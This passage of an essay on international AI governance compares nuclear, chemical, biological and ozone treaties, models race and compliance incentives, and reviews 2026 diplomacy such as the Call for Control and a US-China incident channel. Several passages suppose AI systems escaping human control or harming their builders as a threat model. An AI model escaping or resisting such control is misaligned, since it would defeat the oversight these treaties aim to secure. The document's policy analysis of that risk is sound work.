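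Much of this difference existed before the countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the roughly four years before signing. The IMF had encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. After correcting for this selection, including causes nobody could observe directly, von Stein concluded that the promise itself had little power to constrain governments.

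Beth Simmons, whose earlier work von Stein had challenged, replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argued that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and still change what those states do later. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method, partly because it relied on strong assumptions about the data. The exchange leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but the problem they debated would arise with AI, because a country without an AI industry could sign a limit on training and comply without changing anything.

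Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is, if the countries with the most serious problems are the most eager to join. The synthesis associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour, but every UN member except the United States has ratified it, which leaves almost no countries for comparison. Selection also weakens the finding on enforcement, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. The finding is a good reason to put penalties into an AI treaty, but it doesn't prove that they would work.

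### Five attempts at control

Averages cannot show how a particular clause worked or failed, so individual cases are needed as well.

| Agreement | Dates | Membership | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Proposed in 1946 | Never adopted | The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Opened in 1968, in force since 1970 | About 190 states, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
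| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opened in 1993, in force since 1997 | 193 states | Parties had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Opened in 1972, in force since 1975 | Nearly 190 states | The Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale |
| Montreal Protocol | Agreed in 1987, in force since 1989 | 197 states and the EU | Parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls |

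### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium, and states could do safer work under licence. According to *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, this would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant the authority did not run would be an "unambiguous danger signal".

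Baruch also wanted penalties that no great power could veto. He warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave no time for a long debate about punishment. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that his call for automatic punishment went much further than the earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal.

The two sides also disagreed about who should act first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that the Soviet Union proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet government argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. Neither side changed its position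 in six months of talks. The Soviet Union, unwilling to give up its veto, abstained in the commission's vote.

Each government had reason to fear going first. The Americans would have given up their bombs before knowing whether inspectors could find Soviet ones, and the Soviet government would have opened its mines and factories with only a promise that the Americans would disarm.

A better timetable might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that it had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, even the US administration had lost hope. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement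 was possible or even desirable. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

An AI treaty could still avoid repeating the quarrel. A country with the strongest models will want to keep them running until inspections have proved reliable, while its rival will hesitate to admit inspectors first. The clause on entry into force could require both sides to take a series of small steps, each on the same day, so that neither would risk much if the other failed to take the next one. They might first declare their data centres, then each admit inspectors to one of them, and only later halt a listed system for testing.

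The veto is harder to deal with, because the United States and China might not join without one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft gives both countries a veto. One compromise would be to make a modest penalty automatic, such as a suspension of chip exports after a failed shutdown test, and keep the veto for anything more severe.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and undeclared sites

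The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dropped the idea of international ownership and gave states unequal duties instead. As Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes, states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology. The others promised not to acquire weapons and accepted safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. In return, the nuclear states agreed to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline, and the treaty offered cooperation on civilian nuclear energy.

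Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted a duty that inspectors can verify, which is not to divert plutonium to weapons. The nuclear states promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, which inspectors can't check. Many of the states without weapons have complained about this arrangement ever since. An AI treaty that let the leading countries keep their strongest systems and stopped everyone else from building similar ones would invite the same complaint. Its drafters could reduce the imbalance by giving the leading countries duties with deadlines, such as a shutdown test every 90 days.

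The NPT's record is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are nine today. The treaty was not the only cause, since American and Soviet alliances also gave many countries a reason not to build bombs.

Safeguards originally concentrated on material that states had declared. Iraq, a party to the treaty, exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme, partly at a nuclear complex that IAEA inspectors were already visiting. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more of their activities and lets inspectors visit undeclared locations and take environmental samples. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but each had to agree to it separately. An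 AI treaty should therefore give inspectors access to undeclared sites from the start, because the states that most need inspecting may refuse it later.

Even good evidence does not ensure a response. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements for AI policymakers, describes the case of Iran. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA found Iran in breach but could only report it to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran accepted limits in a 2015 deal. In 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions, so Iran lost much of the benefit it had been promised. Iran then reduced its compliance.

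Nuclear inspectors also have more time than AI inspectors would. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within about a month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates in its draft that a hidden site with 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in 12 days. AI inspectors working to the IAEA's timetable would often discover such a run after it had ended.

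### The Chemical Weapons Convention and private industry

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lists chemicals in three schedules according to their danger and commercial use, and states must declare plants that handle more than set amounts. Inspectors can visit private factories as well as military sites. Each state must enact criminal penalties for violations and have a national authority that deals with the inspectors' organisation.

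The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for AI companies than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain between states, because it attaches duties to measurable quantities and lets useful production continue. But its lists of controlled chemicals can be slow to change. After the attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the parties agreed in November 2019 to add such agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The convention has a simplified procedure for updating its lists, but an annex of AI abilities would need a much faster one.

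The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory, with 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. According to Wasil and colleagues, the other state cannot refuse, and the inspection can be stopped only by a three-quarters vote of the 41-member Executive Council, or at least 31 votes. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if both the United States and China agree. Negotiators could copy the chemical convention's voting rule almost word for word.

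Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are weaker in practice than on paper. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site, while a site with 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden AI training run in 28 hours. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. No state is known to have requested one, perhaps because governments fear being wrong, revealing their intelligence sources or provoking a request in return. An AI treaty could make short-notice visits routine by choosing some sites at random, so that no government would have to make an accusation first.

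The Chemical Weapons Convention has had mixed results. The United States and Russia both missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, and Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria. The convention's procedures worked best with states that had already decided to disarm.

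### The Biological Weapons Convention and a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire category of weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositary governments, ran a secret programme called Biopreparat. Wasil and colleagues report that it employed over 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991 and produced anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. The programme came to light when one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect.

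An earlier clue came in 1979, when anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector could go and check. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

The case also gives reason to doubt that a large AI project would soon produce a whistleblower. Biopreparat employed far more people than are listed as contributors to a leading AI model, yet it stayed secret for years. Private meetings with inspectors and rewards for disclosure might have helped, but Soviet scientists had neither.

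States tried to repair the treaty afterwards. Since 1987 governments have written and exchanged annual reports on their own laboratories and disease outbreaks. Negotiators later drafted a protocol with inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that a cheating state could still hide banned work in legitimate, undeclared facilities and worrying about commercial secrets. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, states would struggle to agree on new biosecurity obligations in today's political climate. Governments that accept a ban on dangerous AI now and leave verification for later might also wait decades for it.

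### The Montreal Protocol and adjustable limits

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The first version required only a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. The parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and then brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

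The parties to the Montreal Protocol could move quickly because it distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment tightens the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notification, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

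The same distinction would suit training thresholds. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A threshold would be out of date by a factor of 1.7 after six months (3^0.5), and by a factor of 27 after three years, the interval between reviews in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Parties would more readily accept being bound by changes they voted against if those changes could affect only numbers in an annex, within a range fixed in the treaty.

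The protocol also bars parties from trading controlled chemicals with non-parties, and the import ban extends to some products that contain the chemicals. A country outside the treaty therefore had a shrinking market and few suppliers. Developing countries also received more time to comply and, from 1990, money from a special fund. This combination probably did more to bring in reluctant governments than penalties or payments alone would have.

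Customs officers can stop a shipment of AI chips much as they stop a shipment of CFCs, but they cannot stop someone from downloading a published model. The ban on CFCs was also easier to monitor, because emissions can be detected in the air, while an illegal copy of an AI system leaves no comparable trace. In 2018 scientists reported that air measurements showed an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Later research traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

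Cheap substitutes made the commitment easier to keep, since people could still have refrigerators. In the 2022 synthesis, environmental treaties had no measurable effect on average, but the protocol suggests that a few well-designed ones may succeed even if most do not.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear precedents have influenced AI policy more than the chemical, biological and ozone treaties have. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a counterpart to the US nuclear regulator (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The comparison is strongest for chips, which inspectors can track from the few factories that make them, much as they account for uranium. CyberScoop notes that data and algorithms are almost impossible to control.

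Nuclear accounting is a much weaker guide to controlling existing models than to limiting training, because copying a model takes only storage, whereas building another bomb takes more plutonium. For existing models, the relevant precedents are the Chemical Weapons Convention's duties on private operators and the IAEA's access to undeclared sites.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several other differences. Private companies lead AI development and already sell it widely, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work, whose economic value was unclear. People had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, while some dangers of AI remain theoretical. A country gains little from more warheads once it can retaliate after any attack, but better AI has no obvious point at which it stops being an advantage. This last difference is probably the most serious obstacle to a treaty, because a government that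 expects further gains will be reluctant to accept a permanent limit.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, rejects the Cold War hotline as the main template for AI because nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, stay in known places and have chains of command, while most AI risk has none of these features. He also argues that AI changes fast, citing OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. He wants an early-warning system instead. Such a system would suit incidents that spread through many networks, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to stop the AI system responsible.

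*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports that critics such as Divyansh Kaushik, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero emphasise that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon. Others stress that AI is digital and hard to detect, or that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still supply concepts and warnings, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

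Her defence is partly convincing, since the dispute over timing in the Baruch Plan negotiations could recur with any technology in which one state leads. But she selected works that drew policy lessons from nuclear cases, so their writers were likely to find the comparison useful. The review shows how researchers use the analogy, but it provides much less evidence about whether their recommendations would work.

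### Verification, penalties and consensus

Besides the IAEA and the two weapons conventions, Wasil and colleagues examine the START treaties. START I, between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), let each side keep inspectors at certain missile sites around the clock, which is a useful precedent for monitoring chip factories. Its successor, New START, shows that unrelated disputes can disrupt a two-party treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine, although both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads.

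The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, makes decisions by consensus. Russia has therefore been able to obstruct updates to the agreement's control lists, and the other members cannot expel it. An AI agreement that needed every member's consent to revise its annexes could become outdated in the same way, and more quickly.

Wasil and colleagues conclude from these cases that verification is essential. The synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues seems to point the other way, since it found that oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. The two findings are compatible if oversight often means a committee that reads governments' reports, as it does in many human rights treaties, which is a much weaker check than an inspector who can enter a factory. The case studies cannot show whether verification improves results, because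 five chosen agreements provide no comparison group. But penalties for cheating require evidence that someone has cheated, so negotiators have little reason to choose between verification and penalties.

A treaty's success may depend heavily on what it restricts. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that arms control depends on whether it is feasible and whether states want it, given a weapon's military value and how horrific it is. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This suggests that a ban on building more capable AI would be hard to achieve. A duty to keep existing systems under control would demand less, because states could continue using any system they were able to stop.

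## Theory of which states would join and comply

A government can believe a treaty would make its country safer and still refuse to join it. If other countries slow their most dangerous AI work, a country that stays out benefits from their restraint and can use the time to catch up. Economists call this free riding. If every government reasons this way, none of them will sign. Anthropic described the same collective action problem among companies when it dropped its pledge to pause.

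A government may also refuse because it fears being the only one to hold back, even if it would gladly do so alongside its rival. Penalties help deter free riding, but a fearful government mainly needs proof of what its rival is doing.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), the economist Scott Barrett argues that treaties have to be self-enforcing because no world authority can make a state join a treaty or keep it. Each member must do better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating. His earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), modelled such treaties in two ways, and in both models they achieved little when many countries shared a resource.

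An invented example with ten states shows why. A state that holds back loses 5 points but gives every state, itself included, 1 point of safety. If all ten hold back, each gets 10 − 5 = 5 points. But a state that drops out while the other nine continue gets 9, so members keep leaving until only six remain. Those six get 1 point each, while the four outside get 6 each. If one more left, the remaining five would gain nothing by continuing and would stop, so each of the six has a reason to stay.

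Now suppose that each state's restraint gives every state 2 points. Full cooperation would be worth 15 points to each, but three members are enough to make restraint worthwhile (3 × 2 − 5 = 1), so only three stay. The treaty achieves 30 per cent of the possible gain, down from 60 per cent before. Barrett similarly concludes from his own models that cooperation is often hardest when it would do the most good. Free riding is then so tempting that only very heavy penalties would deter it, and states may doubt that anyone would impose them.

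AI differs from this example in two ways. Few states can build the most capable systems, which helps, because Barrett finds that two patient states can sustain full cooperation where three or more may fail. But the benefit of each state's restraint depends more on what the others do. If nine states hold back and the tenth loses control of a very capable system, the nine may have gained little.

### Minimum participation

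A condition on entry into force can discourage free riding. If the treaty in the first example needed all ten states to ratify it, joining would bring each of them 5 points and refusing would bring none. But if one state refused, the other nine would still get 4 points each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause. A state that foresaw this could refuse and wait.

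The clause also gives bargaining power to any state whose ratification the others need. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after enough of them had ratified it. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that after the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. They got it, and the treaty achieved less as a result. If an AGI treaty could not start without both the United States and China, either could demand an exemption for its military systems.

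### Penalties for outsiders and violators

The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty had to be carried out by the country that broke the rules. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but before agreeing to its limit for that period, it could insist on a looser one. Barrett contrasts this with a World Trade Organization dispute. In 2003 the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, because the United States had kept illegal tariffs on steel. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect.

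An AGI treaty should let other states penalize a violator, for instance by stopping chip exports to it. The penalty should also apply to states that leave or never join, because otherwise a violator could escape it by withdrawing.

States will believe a threatened trade penalty only if the countries imposing it would benefit from doing so. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was credible because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. AI companies could similarly move their training abroad, which gives members a reason to withhold chips from outsiders. The threat would work best against states that depend on imported chips, and would be much weaker against the United States or China, since each could retaliate.

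### The race without a treaty

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what rival teams would do if they could not make binding promises. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

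If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, the team adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at:

> s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams or greater enmity therefore means less safety. The table applies the model's formulas with μ set at 2, so capability can affect the score up to twice as much as safety can.

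| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal to who wins, adding teams can even reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

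This may be weaker evidence against inspections than it seems, because the teams in the model choose once and cannot respond to one another's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low, and the leader slows down to let safety research catch up when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

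In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, stopping is permanent, and better monitoring can also tempt a firm to wait until its rival has stopped. Both models are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think they may also apply to the United States and China. Together, the models suggest that inspectors should report whether a state has kept its limits but reveal as little as possible about how close it is to the leader.

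### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose that two states have agreed on a limit. Secret cheating gains a state *g*, getting caught costs it *L*, and the chance of getting caught is *p*. Compliance pays if:

> p × L > g

If a state gains 10 by cheating (*g*) and loses 40 if caught (*L*), the chance of detection must exceed 25 per cent to deter it. Its expected loss is 8 when the chance of detection is 20 per cent and 12 when it is 30 per cent.

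These figures assume that the penalty always follows detection. If a veto or fear of retaliation left only an even chance of punishment after detection, the expected penalty for getting caught would fall to 20, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 per cent.

The condition fails if a government believes that the winner takes everything. If *g* is 1,000, the probability of detection would have to exceed 2,500 per cent, which is impossible. *L* might also shrink, because nobody could punish a state that had already won. Such a government would expect its rival to cheat for the same reason, so it would have little faith in the treaty even if it wanted to comply.

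Early detection helps, because a cheat that is stopped in time does not keep its gain. The condition then becomes:

> p > g ÷ (g + L)

The required chance of detection falls to 20 per cent when *g* is 10, and to 96 per cent when *g* is 1,000. A 96 per cent chance is at least possible, but it is about twice the 47 per cent of careful violations that six checks caught in the earlier illustration.

The calculation changes again if both states believe that an uncontrolled system would harm its builder too. Suppose a system built in haste has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control and harming its builder by *H*. If *H* is 50, the expected harm is 7.5, which reduces the gain from cheating from 10 to 2.5. By the first formula, a detection chance of just over 6 per cent is then enough to deter cheating. If *H* is above 67, a state expects to lose by cheating even if it is certain not to be caught.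 A government that values winning at 1,000 would have to put *H* at almost 6,700 before this risk alone deterred it.

Fear of disaster restrains a state less if it expects its rival to race anyway, because it then faces much of the danger whatever it does. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

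For two equally capable states, a winner that takes everything and little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

| How bad a state considers loss of control, if a safe win is worth 1 | What it does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races, even if its rival pauses |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Pauses only if its rival pauses |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses, even if its rival races |

In the middle range, a treaty with good verification could determine whether states cooperate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) places the real situation in this range and calls it a trust dilemma.

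A state that is behind is harder to persuade. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning when both pause, the laggard joins only if it estimates the harm at more than 3.1, while the leader's threshold falls almost to zero. Negotiators may therefore have to offer the laggard an extra incentive, such as a share of the benefits. If the loser of the race keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the threshold for equal states falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

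### Three designs for membership

An agreement could begin with the United States and China. In theory, an agreement between two states is the easiest to sustain, since each knows whom to blame for a breach and can respond by resuming its own work. But companies could move to other countries, and a government holding stolen model weights would not be bound by the agreement. Other states might also resent limits they had no part in writing. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, warns that talks about stability between the two powers could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else.

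Middle powers such as Germany, Canada and Singapore could form a coalition under their own agreement and press the United States and China to join. Limiting their own AI development would do little to slow the race, but they could close their markets to AI from any country that refused inspections, and the Netherlands could withhold ASML's chip-making machines. Each member would lose access to some of the best AI systems and would prefer to leave the ban to the others, so the ban should take effect only after states with a large enough share of the market have ratified the agreement.

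The Tribune argues that competition between Washington and Beijing for markets gives countries like India some leverage. Barrett's account of climate diplomacy suggests that the coalition would need to use that leverage. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same, and at Kyoto it offered a 15 per cent cut in emissions on similar terms. The others refused both times. A promise to do more if others follow seems weaker than a threat to close a market.

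**Universal membership through the UN** would give the treaty the most legitimacy and leave violators no country outside the rules. But most UN members have no leading AI developer and would give up little by joining, and a treaty that needs every state's consent tends to require little of any of them. Barrett notes that by 2008 nearly every state had joined the UN climate convention and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. Universal membership would suit undemanding duties that become more useful as more states join, such as reporting incidents and searching data centres for an escaped system.

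Barrett advised negotiating separate but linked agreements on climate, each enforced in the way that suited it. For AI, the United States, China and the chip-making states could accept inspections and limits on training, while a UN treaty covered incident notification. A dispute over training limits would then be less likely to delay incident notifications.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think threats could achieve much of what a treaty would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a counterpart to nuclear deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and threatens its rivals, or loses control and threatens everyone. Rivals have a motive to intervene in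 both cases, for example by cyberattack, and the threat alone might be enough to deter the state.

Deterrence of this kind does not need ratification or an inspectorate. In the two-state example, successful sabotage removes the cheating state's gain and also imposes a penalty. But a state that valued winning at 1,000 would still cheat unless sabotage worked more than 96 per cent of the time.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other conditions for success: the forbidden activity must be clear and observable, and the threatening state must be able and willing to act. It gives reasons to doubt that these conditions will be met for AI, including that governments may be too slow to develop the methods. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* adds that the threats would never settle into a stable balance and would make miscalculation more likely.

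In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. MIRI defended the clause on military strikes in its draft agreement in much the same way. That prediction is plausible, but the stabilising measures Hendrycks and Khoja want would have to include an agreed line that states must not cross and some way to observe whether they have crossed it. Those are two of the hardest parts of a treaty to negotiate, so relying on sabotage would not avoid the main difficulties.

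The threat of attack would also do little about existing systems, since copies of them may be anywhere. It does not oblige anyone to maintain a working shutdown procedure or warn other countries of an accident.

### What assumed payoffs cannot show

Nobody has measured the payoffs in these models. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every team equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers in its tables beyond how they rank the outcomes. In the two-state example, raising *H* from 50 to 70 removes any need for inspections, and no experiment can show which figure is right.

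Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers' opinions. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear loss of control includes open letters, polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause. Their formulas can show how much a government would have to fear loss of control before choosing to pause, but not how much any government actually fears it.

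The models also treat each state as a single player with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. Such a party might reject a treaty that its country should sign according to every calculation here.

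## What governments agreed and refused in 2026

What governments did in 2026 gives some evidence of what they would accept in a treaty, and that evidence doesn't depend on assumed payoffs. In September, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Control of the technology was one of the main themes. A government gives up little by agreeing that people should stay in control, but much more by letting outsiders collect evidence about its laboratories and data centres and report what they find.

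### The Call for Control

On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers, led by Norway and Finland, published a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), declares that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is almost the invented summit clause from the first section, and it has the same weakness, because AI cannot owe a duty. The three requests that follow are at least addressed to someone:

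- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold.

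Only a law could make the testing in the first request mandatory. The third request matters most for a treaty because it puts verification and capability thresholds into a statement by heads of government, but it doesn't commit anyone to creating the institution. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing methods for national agencies to use. If a system crossed a threshold, the institution could call a meeting but would have no power under the text to order a halt.

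The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, counts 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the Commission's president. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Japan had not signed at the launch, though the statement remained open to other leaders. A missing signature doesn't prove opposition, since President Emmanuel Macron of France pressed for stronger controls at the UN the next day.

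None of the nine companies graded in the 2026 AI Safety Index is headquartered in a signatory country, so these governments could not easily license the leading developers at home. As a coalition of middle powers, they do have leverage through their markets and the Dutch chip-making machines, and they can inspect data centres on their own territory.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted more practical measures. He urged every country to license AI companies immediately, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous development and exclude from its market companies that fail basic safety requirements. The signatories could pass licensing and market rules without waiting for the United States or China. Instead, they signed a request to explore an institution, which let them avoid the difficulties of passing such rules.

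### The American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. An AI treaty could make such talks more durable by requiring each party to maintain a permanent contact point.

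In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on artificial intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Before the talks began, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to try to define basic terms such as "frontier model". After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but this shared name did not establish how to decide which systems the talks should cover.

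The White House published the outcome late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", meet next by November, and set up a channel for incidents. The next day both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

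The White House did not define which incidents call for a warning, so either government could keep the channel open and never send a warning without breaking any promise.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into two groups: accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks with AI. The channel suits the first group better, because a government can report an accident without admitting hostile intent but is unlikely to announce its own attack. It might still use the channel to deny responsibility for someone else's attack, though the other side would have to decide whether to believe it.

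Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the United States and China could agree on, given their relations. He argued that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still saw value in talks that helped each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

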